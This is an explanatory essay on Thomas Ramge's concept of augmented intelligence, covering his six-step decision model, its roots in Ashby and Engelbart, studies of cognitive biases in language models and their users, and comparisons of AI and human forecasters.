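# Thomas Ramge on augmented intelligence and human decision-making with AI

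## Thomas Ramge and the idea of augmented intelligence

Thomas Ramge is a German non-fiction author and researcher who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) should strengthen human judgment, not replace it. This approach is usually called augmented intelligence, in which a person draws on patterns a machine finds in data but still makes the decision. Ramge set out the view most fully in *Augmented Intelligence* (2020), a short German book whose subtitle translates as "how we decide better with data and AI". Both the term and the idea predate Ramge, who tries to turn the idea into practical advice on making decisions, for managers as well as for shoppers overwhelmed by an online catalogue.

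Ramge came to the subject as a journalist. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile page, *Dr. phil. Thomas Ramge*, he started as a radio host and television reporter for the public broadcaster ARD and later became a political correspondent for Deutsche Welle TV. His first books dealt with German political scandals and the Flick industrial dynasty. Data became a main theme in 2012, when he co-wrote a book on customer data. In 2017 he and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor, published *Das Digital* (in English *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*). On his website, *Dr. Thomas Ramge*, he counts about twenty books and more than two million copies sold. Recent titles cover ageing, geoengineering and geopolitical risk. He therefore writes about AI as an explainer of other people's research. He has also held that role commercially, as the Weizenbaum Institute lists him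 as "Chief Explaining Officer" of QuantCo, a German-American analytics company. That gave him a professional stake in the data analysis he argues for.

Ramge also holds a doctorate in the sociology of technology from Braunschweig University of Art, on decision-making with AI. In *KI und Roboter*, a 2023 podcast from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), he described the subject of his doctorate as the automation of decisions by AI systems, which suggests that he has worked on automated decisions as well as augmented intelligence. He was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin from February to April 2020. He is now an associated researcher at the Einstein Center Digital Future in Berlin and a senior fellow at the St.Gallen Collegium in Switzerland, where the 2026/27 fellows are working on digital sovereignty, the question of how far societies control the digital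 technology they depend on.

### The book and its aim

Reclam published *Augmented Intelligence* in 2020 as number 19689 of its Universal-Bibliothek, a long-running series of small, cheap paperbacks. It also published a special edition with the same seven chapters. The text is about 100 pages long. An English edition, *Augmented Intelligence: Making Better Decisions with Data & AI*, followed in 2023.

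Ramge wrote the foreword in the first year of the coronavirus pandemic, and begins with a case in which data gave little help. In the spring of 2020 politicians had to decide on lockdowns without knowing exactly how the virus spread, how many people already had it or whether closing schools would do any good. The charts they had were based on incomplete or estimated figures, and offered what Ramge calls *Scheinevidenz*, the appearance of evidence. Although the book favours machine help, Ramge limits his claim from the start. He says he has no operating manual for decisions of that kind, and that any author who promised one would probably be pathologically overconfident.

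Ramge asks two smaller questions: why people find it so hard to decide, and how help from a machine could raise human "decision intelligence" when they do. He is looking for ways AI systems can become *Intelligenzverstärker*, amplifiers of intelligence, in decision-making.

The chapters follow from those questions. According to the foreword, the first two cover the basics of decision-making and explain why every decision, not only those made in a pandemic, involves uncertainty and incomplete data. In the third, Ramge explains augmented intelligence and presents a six-step model for making decisions. In the fourth, he examines where algorithms help with those steps and where they help little or not at all. The fifth is about coping with too many options, and the sixth, "The fully automatic company", is about decisions that computers can make better than managers. The foreword does not summarize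 the last chapter, "Intuition assistance", but according to its subtitle, it gives reasons why machines can help people question themselves.

### Decision support and automated decisions

Ramge writes that augmented intelligence grows out of combining the human brain's cognitive abilities with machine pattern recognition. Others define it similarly. Moritz Kirste's German handbook chapter, also called *Augmented Intelligence*, describes a field of research based on the assumption that human and computer-based thinking ideally complement each other. Researchers at TU Darmstadt use the term for better decisions that result from human expertise and information systems working together.

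None of these definitions specifies who makes the final decision. Ramge answers this a page later in the foreword, where he writes that intelligent machines will not do people's slow thinking for them or spare them the agony of having to decide. He regards this as good, because people become who they are through their decisions.

For Ramge, a decision also has to be open. When everything is clear, a person is carrying out a logical conclusion rather than deciding. Engineers describe decisions similarly. In *Augmented Decision Making*, the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB says a decision problem exists when several courses of action are possible, the person is unsure which to take, and the choice affects the surroundings.

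Software can enter such a problem in two ways. In decision support, a machine supplies forecasts, options or objections and a person chooses. In an automated decision, a machine chooses and acts without a person approving the individual case. Ramge gave a small example of the former in The Experiment's *The Coming Age of AI*, a question-and-answer piece that his American publisher put out in 2019. A dermatologist fed a picture of a dark mole on Ramge's arm into an AI system. The system classed the spot as harmless, and the doctor agreed. Had the practice sent Ramge home on the strength of the picture alone, with no doctor looking at the result, the same software would have made an automated decision. The difference lies in the arrangement around the software and has nothing to do with how clever the software is. (The anecdote leaves out whether the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the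 machine's. That matters, since a doctor who only nods at a verdict is adding very little to it.)

The boundary has become harder to see with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as calendars, databases or even bank accounts. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025) likens older chatbots to oracles that people consult, and agents to a genie in a bottle. Agents take a request, break it into steps and deliver a result without having to get each step confirmed. By the definitions above, every unconfirmed choice is an automated decision, even though the whole process can feel like support because a person gave the order.

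### Two older versions of the idea

*Intelligenzverstärker* is the literal German for "intelligence amplifier", a term from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), treated intelligence as the power to select appropriately. On this view, solving a problem means picking a workable answer out of many useless ones. Engines already multiplied muscle power, with a person supplying a little control and the machine supplying the force, and Ashby thought machines could multiply the power of selection too. People would state what counts as a solution, and a machine would run through possibilities until it found one that met the test.

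The American engineer Douglas Engelbart adapted the notion in his 1962 report "Augmenting Human Intellect". He wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He thought this required improving a whole system, made up of a person, their language, tools and working methods, and the training to use them. A better tool would achieve little if people kept working as before.

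In Ashby's account, a person sets the goal and leaves the choosing to the machine, which comes close to an automated decision, whereas Engelbart has the person work on the problem throughout. Ramge names neither man in the foreword. He uses Ashby's vocabulary, but he proposes a method for deciding with machine help at some steps, which is much closer to Engelbart's idea.

"Augmentation" has never been a clear-cut category, either. An online reading list, *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), includes Ashby's machines alongside Montessori schooling, memory, drugs and genetic tampering. The competing term, "artificial intelligence", has a clearer origin. John McCarthy coined it for a 1956 research conference at Dartmouth College, and he also co-edited the volume containing Ashby's paper, published the same year.

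### What the machine does, and what the mind does

The "machine pattern recognition" in Ramge's definition is mostly machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. This doesn't work for things people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a face. In machine learning, the programmer sets a goal and a framework, and the program adjusts itself by working through examples. Maciej Zweiffel, a media scholar at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, retells one of Ramge's illustrations in *Współdziałanie człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), a review in the Polish journal *Politeja*. To get a computer to recognise horses, developers give it many pictures labelled as horses. The computer builds a pattern from them, a sort of list of features. Each correct identification strengthens certain connections in its network, which makes the next picture easier to identify.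 Feedback from users continues the process, as every search or online purchase gives the system another example.

A program that learns from past cases also learns their flaws. Zweiffel reports Ramge's example of simulated lending decisions, in which neural networks (the layered programs behind most current AI) made decisions in ways that resembled human stereotyping. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct human prejudice with a machine, and it is one reason researchers want "explainable AI", which shows how it arrived at a result.

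A large language model is a machine-learning system that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train further to give useful answers in ordinary language. The public came to know such systems through ChatGPT, which reached the market in November 2022 and was soon followed by many others (Grimm, Trost and Zöllner, *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt*). Ramge's book appeared two years earlier, in 2020. He could assume his readers knew machines that made forecasts, sorted things and recommended products, but few people then had one that could argue with them.

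On the human side, the idea relies mainly on two concepts from psychology. The first is cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgment that pushes many people in the same direction. Ramge's own example is overconfidence, the habit of trusting one's judgment more than it deserves. The second is the distinction, made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking. Kahneman took these names from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and they refer to ways of thinking rather than parts of the brain. A well-known puzzle that Kahneman used shows the difference. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*,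 the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. Most people can do this calculation, but the intuitive answer comes to mind first and feels complete.

Ramge's central thesis, stated in the foreword, is that AI will help people make more of their decisions in the System 2 way, by rational weighing. This is plausible, since a forecast that contradicts a first impression gives a person a reason to stop and think. But AI could also discourage such weighing, because accepting a fluent answer from a machine takes no more effort than accepting a hunch. Someone who accepts the answer without examining it is still deciding quickly.

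### From *Mensch und Maschine* to "augmented intelligence"

Ramge had written about AI for Reclam before, in *Mensch und Maschine* (2018), "Man and Machine", a general introduction with a different emphasis. It came out in English in 2019 as *Who's Afraid of AI?*, and Reclam issued a new edition in 2024 that covers ChatGPT. The book's first chapter is titled "The next stage of automation: machines make decisions". Ramge told The Experiment in 2019 that, given sound data and a sound framework, AI systems would decide better, faster and more cheaply than truck drivers, sales clerks, doctors and investment bankers, among others. But in the same conversation he called them "idiot savants", useful within narrow specialties and blind to the larger picture. He said people would still make the important decisions, including how much machine help is appropriate.

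Zweiffel reads the 2024 edition as a book about assistance. He highlights Ramge's quotation from Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, who said that what people call artificial intelligence is really technology for raising our own intelligence. Medicine is the main example, because AI still only advises there despite its progress. Zweiffel finds the argument convincing and praises Ramge for not setting people and machines against each other.

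The examples he retells vary more than that verdict suggests. One is a Tesla on autopilot in the left lane at 130 km/h, with a truck ahead on the right signalling to pull out. The car's software has to work out that the flashing light is an indicator, that the Tesla has right of way, and that truck drivers do not always respect this. It then acts without anyone approving the decision. That is an automated decision by any reasonable definition, and calling it "assistance" hides the distinction on which Ramge's later book depends. Another example is IBM's Watson system, which could suggest a therapy from a patient's genome in ten minutes, where the best doctor would need 160 hours. This comparison covers only speed and does not show whether the patients did any better.

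After 2020, Ramge spoke increasingly of strengthening people. He wrote a piece for the Goethe-Institut on "myAI", a personal aid for well-informed decisions, and when asked what app he would like to have by 2030, he wished for one that tells him when he is giving up his autonomy. In the 2023 podcast, he hoped for machines that empower people instead of pestering or manipulating them. In Sleek's *Artificial Intelligence as a Creativity Engine*, an interview with the magazine's publisher, Christian Bracht, he said that "AI" should actually stand for "augmented intelligence". The interview appeared in issue 84, dated spring 2025 (Sleek, 2025), more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

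By then Ramge had access to conversational AI. He said that while writing a policy paper on AI, he used it as a "sparring partner" for questions and first ideas. It sometimes produced nonsense, which he found useful too, as in any brainstorming session. He wrote the text himself and had the AI check it for typing errors.

In the same interview, Ramge predicted that the contest would be between people with AI and people without it. As evidence he cited chess, where teams of humans and computers were for a long time better than computers playing alone. The example is weaker now because chess programs have become strong enough to do without a human partner. If other kinds of decisions go the same way, there will have to be a reason other than better results for keeping a person involved. Ramge's foreword offers one when it says that people become who they are by deciding. This reason concerns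 what deciding does for the person, so it would hold even if the machine chose better.

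## Making a decision in six steps with a machine's help

Ramge's method starts with a rule for judging decisions, taken from decision research, that there are no good decisions, only good and bad decision processes. Deciding involves simulation, in which a person imagines how things might go under each option and then picks one. Nobody can know at that moment whether the choice will turn out well, but people can judge how they arrived at it.

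The book's example is a person who pays €10 for a lottery ticket and wins a €10 million jackpot. The ticket breaks even on average only if the chance of winning is one in a million, since €10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = €10. Ramge notes that the real chance is well below what would justify the price. At one in ten million, for instance, the ticket would be worth €1, ignoring smaller prizes. The winner will still call the purchase the best decision of their life, but winning does not make it rational, because it does not change the odds at which they bought. Ramge allows that a buyer who knew the odds and bought a ticket anyway had at least weighed the decision consciously.

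He even says that people cannot judge a decision afterwards, because looking back is another simulation. This seems too strong for the lottery, where the buyer can easily imagine still having the €10. It is more convincing for choices that change the person who makes them. Here Ramge draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who writes about "transformative experiences" such as having a child. Someone who cannot picture enjoying parenthood may come to love it, and would then judge the choice with different tastes from those they had when they made it. Paul therefore recommends that people ask whether they want to enter a situation that could change them completely, instead of whether they want children. Software might estimate how content similar people are as parents, but this does not remove the difficulty, because those people have already changed.

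Results still matter, because without them nobody could find out which processes are good. A firm that makes a hundred similar choices in the same way can learn from the average. A single result carries much less information, and people tend to overrate it, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team with 3,793 British and American adults, included a test of this bias. Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. A reliable app put the risk of arriving late at 15% on one route and 11% on the other, and they had taken the 11% route. Half learned that the passenger caught the flight, and half that they got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed it. Without AI, the share who wanted the 15% route next time was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after the caught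 one. Among participants who had to consult an AI assistant (Google's Gemini Flash 2.5) before answering, the gap was 10 points.

### Franklin's list and Darwin's

A good process can be simple, like the list of pros and cons that Ramge describes and Benjamin Franklin made popular. Franklin wrote the arguments in two columns and judged how much each one weighed. He crossed out a pro and a con if they weighed the same, and all three arguments if one pro weighed as much as two cons. The arguments left over showed which side was stronger. Ramge says computer scientists would now call this a simple algorithm. The crossing-out is the important part because it keeps a long list of trivial points from outweighing one serious point.

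Charles Darwin used such a list in July 1838, aged 29, to decide whether to marry at all. He had a cousin in mind, but considered the choice of person secondary. He listed company and someone to love, "better than a dog", in favour of marriage, and the terrible waste of time in visiting relatives against it. But Ramge points out from the manuscript that Darwin never did the cancelling. Instead, he pictured a life spent toiling like a neuter bee, found it unbearable and wrote "marry, marry, marry", followed by Q.E.D.

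Darwin's list was hardly a proof. He made it slowly, but a picture in his head settled the matter, and the same can happen to someone looking at a spreadsheet or AI output. Ramge also hints that Darwin failed to put himself in the place of the other people his decision would affect.

### The six steps

Ramge's model has six steps: describe the problem, define goals and values, develop options, gather information, evaluate, and carry out the decision. The foreword does not specify which steps algorithms help with, so the division of labour that follows is an inference. The furniture shop example is invented.

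The shop is losing orders because it cannot deliver, and the owner asks, "Should I buy a van?" That question already contains an answer. A language model can suggest other wordings, such as "How can I deliver more orders next year?", and ask for facts the owner left out. But it relies on what the owner types, and only the owner can find out whether delivery is really the problem. Wording matters because of the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. If a disease threatens 600 people, more people support a programme that is certain to save 200 than one under which 400 are certain to die, although the two are identical. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through six classic decision tasks with a chatbot. More complex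 dialogues increased people's mental load, which in some cases strengthened the framing effect and status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

A machine has less to contribute on goals and values. It can list what other shop owners aim for, point out that two goals conflict, or prompt the owner to consider who else the choice affects, which might have helped Darwin. It cannot settle how much risk this owner should take. Suppose the shop has a loan and would go under if it lost €20,000 in a year. The owner should write down that limit before seeing any forecast, because a promising number makes the limit easy to forget. Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton School similarly told Knowledge at Wharton that good decisions with data take a lot of thinking before anyone looks at the data. If the owner leaves the goals vague, the machine's defaults may take their place. MIT Sloan Management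 Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* cites research showing that generative AI can nudge leaders toward a control-based style. A manager might adopt that style without choosing it.

The owner can think of three options: buy a van, rent one or carry on without. A language model might add a courier contract, or sharing a van with the shop next door, but its suggestions won't account for the neighbour being unreliable. Labroots (2025) describes a study of how well ChatGPT brainstorms on its own. ChatGPT managed individual tasks but often needed a human expert's input on larger ones.

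In the subtitle of his fifth chapter, "Analyse-Paralyse", Ramge offers algorithms and filters as a remedy for having too many options. This makes sense for someone facing thousands of products, but every filter ranks by some criterion, and if the buyer hasn't chosen it, the seller probably has.

Advice can also mislead when there are only three options. BIT offered participants an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which is plainly worse than the bundle and can make the bundle look like a bargain. The decoy pushed participants who had to consult the AI assistant toward the bundle, but not those without AI. In BIT's own trials, the assistant could correctly describe the decoy as a way to sell the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

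Machine pattern recognition is most useful in the information-gathering step. A program could go through the shop's past orders and estimate a 60% chance of high demand next year. The owner still has to decide what is worth finding out and notice what is missing from the records. This step goes wrong when people collect whatever is easiest to get or give the machine biased material.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested the effect of such material on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They gave the models the abstract of one of three research reviews on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered them bets on a coin toss. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the review reported stronger loss aversion, even though the texts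 described it as a bias. The instruction to use only the text provided may have encouraged this, though people who paste a report into a chatbot often give a similar instruction.

Evaluation combines the earlier steps. The table shows the shop's result for the year, in thousands of euros, and the average result under two forecasts.

| Option | High demand | Low demand | Average at 60% chance of high demand | Average at 40% chance |
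|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a van | +40 | −20 | 16 | 4 |
| Rent a van | +20 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each average is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by its probability. For buying at 60%, that is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−20) = 16. Buying has the higher average at 60%, and renting has a slightly higher one at 40%. If *p* is the chance of high demand, buying brings in an average of 60*p* − 20 and renting 25*p* − 5. The two are equal when 35*p* = 15, or *p* is about 43%. The owner can use this threshold to judge how precise the forecast has to be. On averages alone, buying is better whether the true chance is 60% or 75%, so a finer estimate is worth paying for only if it might come out below 43%.

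The averages don't account for the limit on losses. A shop that cannot survive a loss of 20 should not buy at either forecast, because even at 60% it would face a 40% chance of that loss. It should rent and accept an average of 10 instead of 16. The owner has to set this limit, even if a machine supplies the forecast. If the owner just asks a chatbot which option is better, the answer will reflect an attitude to risk that may not be the owner's.

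Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, gave ChatGPT a similar problem. A manager could place a cautious order, which would earn $5,500 if demand was high and $4,500 if it was low, or a bold one, which would earn $9,000 or $1,000. High and low demand were equally likely, so both orders averaged $5,000. In another version, the bold order earned $9,500 when demand was high, which raised its average to $5,250. According to *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, ChatGPT tended to choose the safer option across the study, even where riskier choices might have had better results.

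Evaluation is also the natural place for the "intuition assistance" in the title of Ramge's last chapter. An owner who has already fallen in love with a van could ask a model for the best case against buying it. The owner could also question the model's advice. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking the model the question in the paper's title to reduce bias in its advice.

Software can help carry out the decision by comparing rental contracts, drafting the order and tracking whether demand develops as forecast. The owner has to commit, and should say in advance what would be a reason to stop. Otherwise sunk costs, money that can't be recovered, can keep people on a bad course. In one of BIT's scenarios, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and were then offered a better room for free. The share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they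 had paid a $300 fee than when they had paid a $30 deposit. For those who had to consult the assistant, the gap was 16 points. Writing down the forecast and the reasons on the day of the decision also helps. Without such a note, the owner will probably judge the choice by the year's result, just as the lottery winner does.

### Biases in the machine

Ramge's central thesis, that AI will help people make more of their decisions by slow System 2 thinking, is easier to believe if AI does not just reproduce people's biases. In *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar*, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases, using scenarios from the psychological literature and business versions of the same problems. The models showed human biases in almost half of the experiments. They were overconfident, for example, but did not commit the sunk-cost fallacy. GPT-4 was more accurate than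 GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical solution but more biased on questions of preference. For the six steps, this means GPT-4 was better at the calculations in evaluation and worse at anything that depended on values.

Both models are now old. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. This is encouraging, but the tests are famous and may have been in the models' training data.

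*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on less familiar material and got less reassuring results. Its 30 management scenarios covered six biases. Each had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature added, such as an arbitrary number. The study measured how far the added feature shifted the average answer, as a percentage of the whole scale. Arbitrary numbers pulled answers toward them by about 16%, an anchoring effect also found in people. Framing shifted answers by about 34%, but in the opposite direction from the shift seen in people.

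Kraishan also tested whether writing out intermediate reasoning, a model's version of slow thinking, reduces bias. Models that did this before answering were no less biased than versions that answer straight away, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. There were only five scenarios per bias, and the length of most models' reasoning fell within a fairly narrow range, so much longer reasoning might still make a difference. Asking the models to repeat every number before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, which could be chance.

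A biased adviser can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the person it advises. The framing result suggests they sometimes do. But the owner of the furniture shop can't easily tell which way a given answer is biased.

### Better answers without slower thinking

Studies of people using AI give the thesis some support. Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, had 434 participants make decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT used its standard settings, the exchange significantly reduced the influence of cognitive biases in every scenario. However, every participant talked to ChatGPT, so part of the improvement may come from considering the decision a second time.

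BIT did have a comparison group without AI, and the assistant reduced outcome bias, sunk-cost bias and anchoring relative to that group. To test anchoring, BIT showed participants either 100 or 50,000 at random, then asked them to estimate how many babies are born in the United States each day. The higher number raised the median estimate by 24,000 among people without AI and by 2,000 among those who had to consult it, though the assistant may simply have supplied the correct answer, about 9,900. These comparisons need some caution, because 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, against 70% of those who had to use the assistant. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more comfortable with AI.

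Neither experiment shows that people thought harder. Both teams also tried an assistant that encouraged reflection, which should have worked best if slow thinking was the cause. Wyszynski and colleagues expected it to outperform the standard assistant, but it did not. In the BIT experiment, it did not significantly reduce sunk-cost bias and was less effective against outcome bias than the assistant that gave direct advice, though it did make people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent. When BIT took the assistants away and posed new decoy and sunk-cost problems, the groups no longer differed. Most likely, people mostly adopted a better answer and did not learn to produce one.

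Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this more directly. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven bat-and-ball-style puzzles. About two-thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People without AI got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right on puzzles where the assistant was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it four times out of five. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

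Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. A current model would rarely get such puzzles wrong unless someone told it to, so the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to everyday use. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But deferring is not System 2 thinking, and Ramge's thesis is about how people decide as well as how often they are right.

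Incentives and feedback can weaken this habit. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers, while the comparison group rejected 20%. The owner of the furniture shop has an incentive to decide well but lacks this kind of feedback, because the result of buying or renting is known only once, after a year. By Ramge's own standard, a single result is poor evidence of how well the owner decided.

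## Choosing which decisions to leave to a machine

The owner of the furniture shop chooses a van once and waits a year for a single result. An insurer settles thousands of similar claims and soon learns which ones it misjudged, so it could leave many of them to software, with nobody approving each case. Ramge is willing to hand over such decisions. Two of his claims in the foreword to *Augmented Intelligence* can serve as tests for choosing them, though the foreword contains no checklist. He says that data can predict the future only where the future continues the past, and that people aren't really deciding anything when everything is clear.

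### Where the future continues the past

The foreword opens with the sentence "There are no experts for the future." Ramge ends it by claiming that even the best data let people calculate the future only when it is a "linear continuation" of past and present. When everything changes, algorithms can't calculate the future either.

"Linear" is too strict if taken literally, because software can also project curves. Suppose infections in a town double every week, from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800. A straight line through the first two figures would give 300 and 400 for the next two weeks, but software can project the doubling just as easily. The forecast fails when people start staying at home, because that changes the process behind the earlier numbers. Ramge puts it better in *Mensch und Maschine*, where he says that data from the past give halfway reliable predictions only if nothing fundamental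 changes.

The same passage contains an early version of what he later calls the "prediction paradox", the title of the second chapter of *Augmented Intelligence*. More data and better analysis improve people's forecasts, but digital technology also makes forecasting harder because it changes the world in ways nobody can calculate. A retailer with ten years of sales records can predict next week's demand more accurately than ever, but those predictions become less reliable when a new kind of shopping app draws its customers away.

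Ramge uses Covid-19 as an example of a future that did not continue the past. He recalls that politicians in the spring of 2020 also did not know how many carriers had no symptoms, or who was dying of the virus and who merely with it. Experts disagreed about whether simple masks helped. People could only speculate about what a lockdown would cost, or how far emergency payments would soften the damage. Decision researchers call this uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them. Calculating the averages in the van example required a probability of high demand. In March 2020 there was no comparable number to put into the formula, and a neat chart could hide the gap.

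Better data would have solved only part of the problem, because politicians also faced conflicts between goals. Suppose a perfect model had predicted that closing schools for two months would save 500 lives and make every child miss 40 days of lessons. Politicians would still have had to decide how many lost lessons are acceptable to save a life. According to Ramge, governments almost everywhere except Sweden chose whatever was most likely to reduce the short-term risks, and accepted great long-term harm that nobody could seriously forecast.

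The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar distinction. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about his book on living with algorithms, he explains what he calls the stable world principle. He says algorithms are much better than people at well-defined games such as chess and at routine industrial tasks that do not change unexpectedly, but are not good at tasks that involve human behaviour or predicting the future. He mentions Google's failed attempt to predict the flu, and software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. For cases like the defendant's, he would rather train the experts.

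The failures alone are not enough to support this advice. A judge has to predict the same defendant's behaviour under the same unstable conditions, and may do it less accurately than the software. Deciding whether to trust people or machines requires comparing their performance on the same questions.

### People and machines as forecasters

Researchers have tested human experts in this way for decades. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that specialists did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. They were the most obvious exception when Ramge wrote that there are no experts for the future.

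Machines have now caught up with skilled forecasters on many questions. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), where he says AI agents are increasingly hard for skilled forecasters to beat, though he also works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

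Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems took the top two places in the summer contest. No AI had won the cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Metaculus also sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. The *p*-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals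 beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points.

Results from ForecastBench, a test run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for standard language models. Someone who was always certain and always right would score 100, and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

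The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The distance from 100 is also hard to interpret. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun will rise.

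These results remove one common reason for keeping a decision with a person, the belief that people see further ahead. They also count against Gigerenzer's broad claim that algorithms are poor at predicting the future. Ramge's sentence still holds if being an expert requires foreseeing sudden breaks, but then it applies to people as much as to machines.

The contests provide less evidence about such breaks. Metaculus gives two typical questions from spring 2026: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Both have a clear answer within months, and somebody had already thought to ask them, which is often much of the difficulty with a new virus or technology.

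Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if schools close compared with what will happen if they stay open. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments close schools when infections are already rising, closures will coincide with more infections, even though closing schools may reduce them.

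AI's own progress has been particularly hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander cites this as an example of how top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts dispute that anything is wrong with the forecasters' methods. This is close to Ramge's paradox, because AI improves forecasts in general but develops faster than forecasters expect.

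### When everything is clear

Ramge's other test is whether anything is left to decide. He writes that whoever makes a decision becomes open to attack. But if an invoice matches the order and the goods have arrived, the company simply pays, and a person who checks this by hand adds little that software could not.

If applied strictly, the test would leave very few decisions to machines, because Ramge also says that every decision involves uncertainty. Yet the subtitle of his sixth chapter refers to decisions that computers can make better than managers. Lending shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a bank earns €800 on a loan if the customer repays it and loses €6,000 if not. If the probability of default is *p*, the average result is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, or 800 − 6,800*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below about 11.8%. For an applicant with an 8% risk, the bank can expect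 €256 on average. If its rule is to lend whenever the average is positive, approval follows automatically.

Nobody knows whether this customer will repay, but the bank can check whether about 8% of thousands of similar customers default, so this is a case of risk. If a recession doubles the default rate to 16%, the bank loses an average of €288 on the same loan, so the first test applies.

Lending software can correct itself to some extent. In *Mensch und Maschine*, Ramge describes a system that tightens its criteria when too many of the loans it approved go bad. The correction comes only after the losses, however, and it works better for mistaken approvals than for mistaken rejections, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. Somebody at the bank still has to choose the rule, watch for changes in the economy and perhaps lend to a few people the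 software would turn down.

### Offices, managers and care homes

Ramge's examples of automation range from clerical work to top management. In *Mensch und Maschine*, he mentions the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual, where IBM's Watson checked customers' claims, and trading programs that place buy orders automatically. At the hedge fund Bridgewater, algorithms decided on investments, and a system he calls a "robo-boss" suggested business strategies, team composition, promotions and dismissals.

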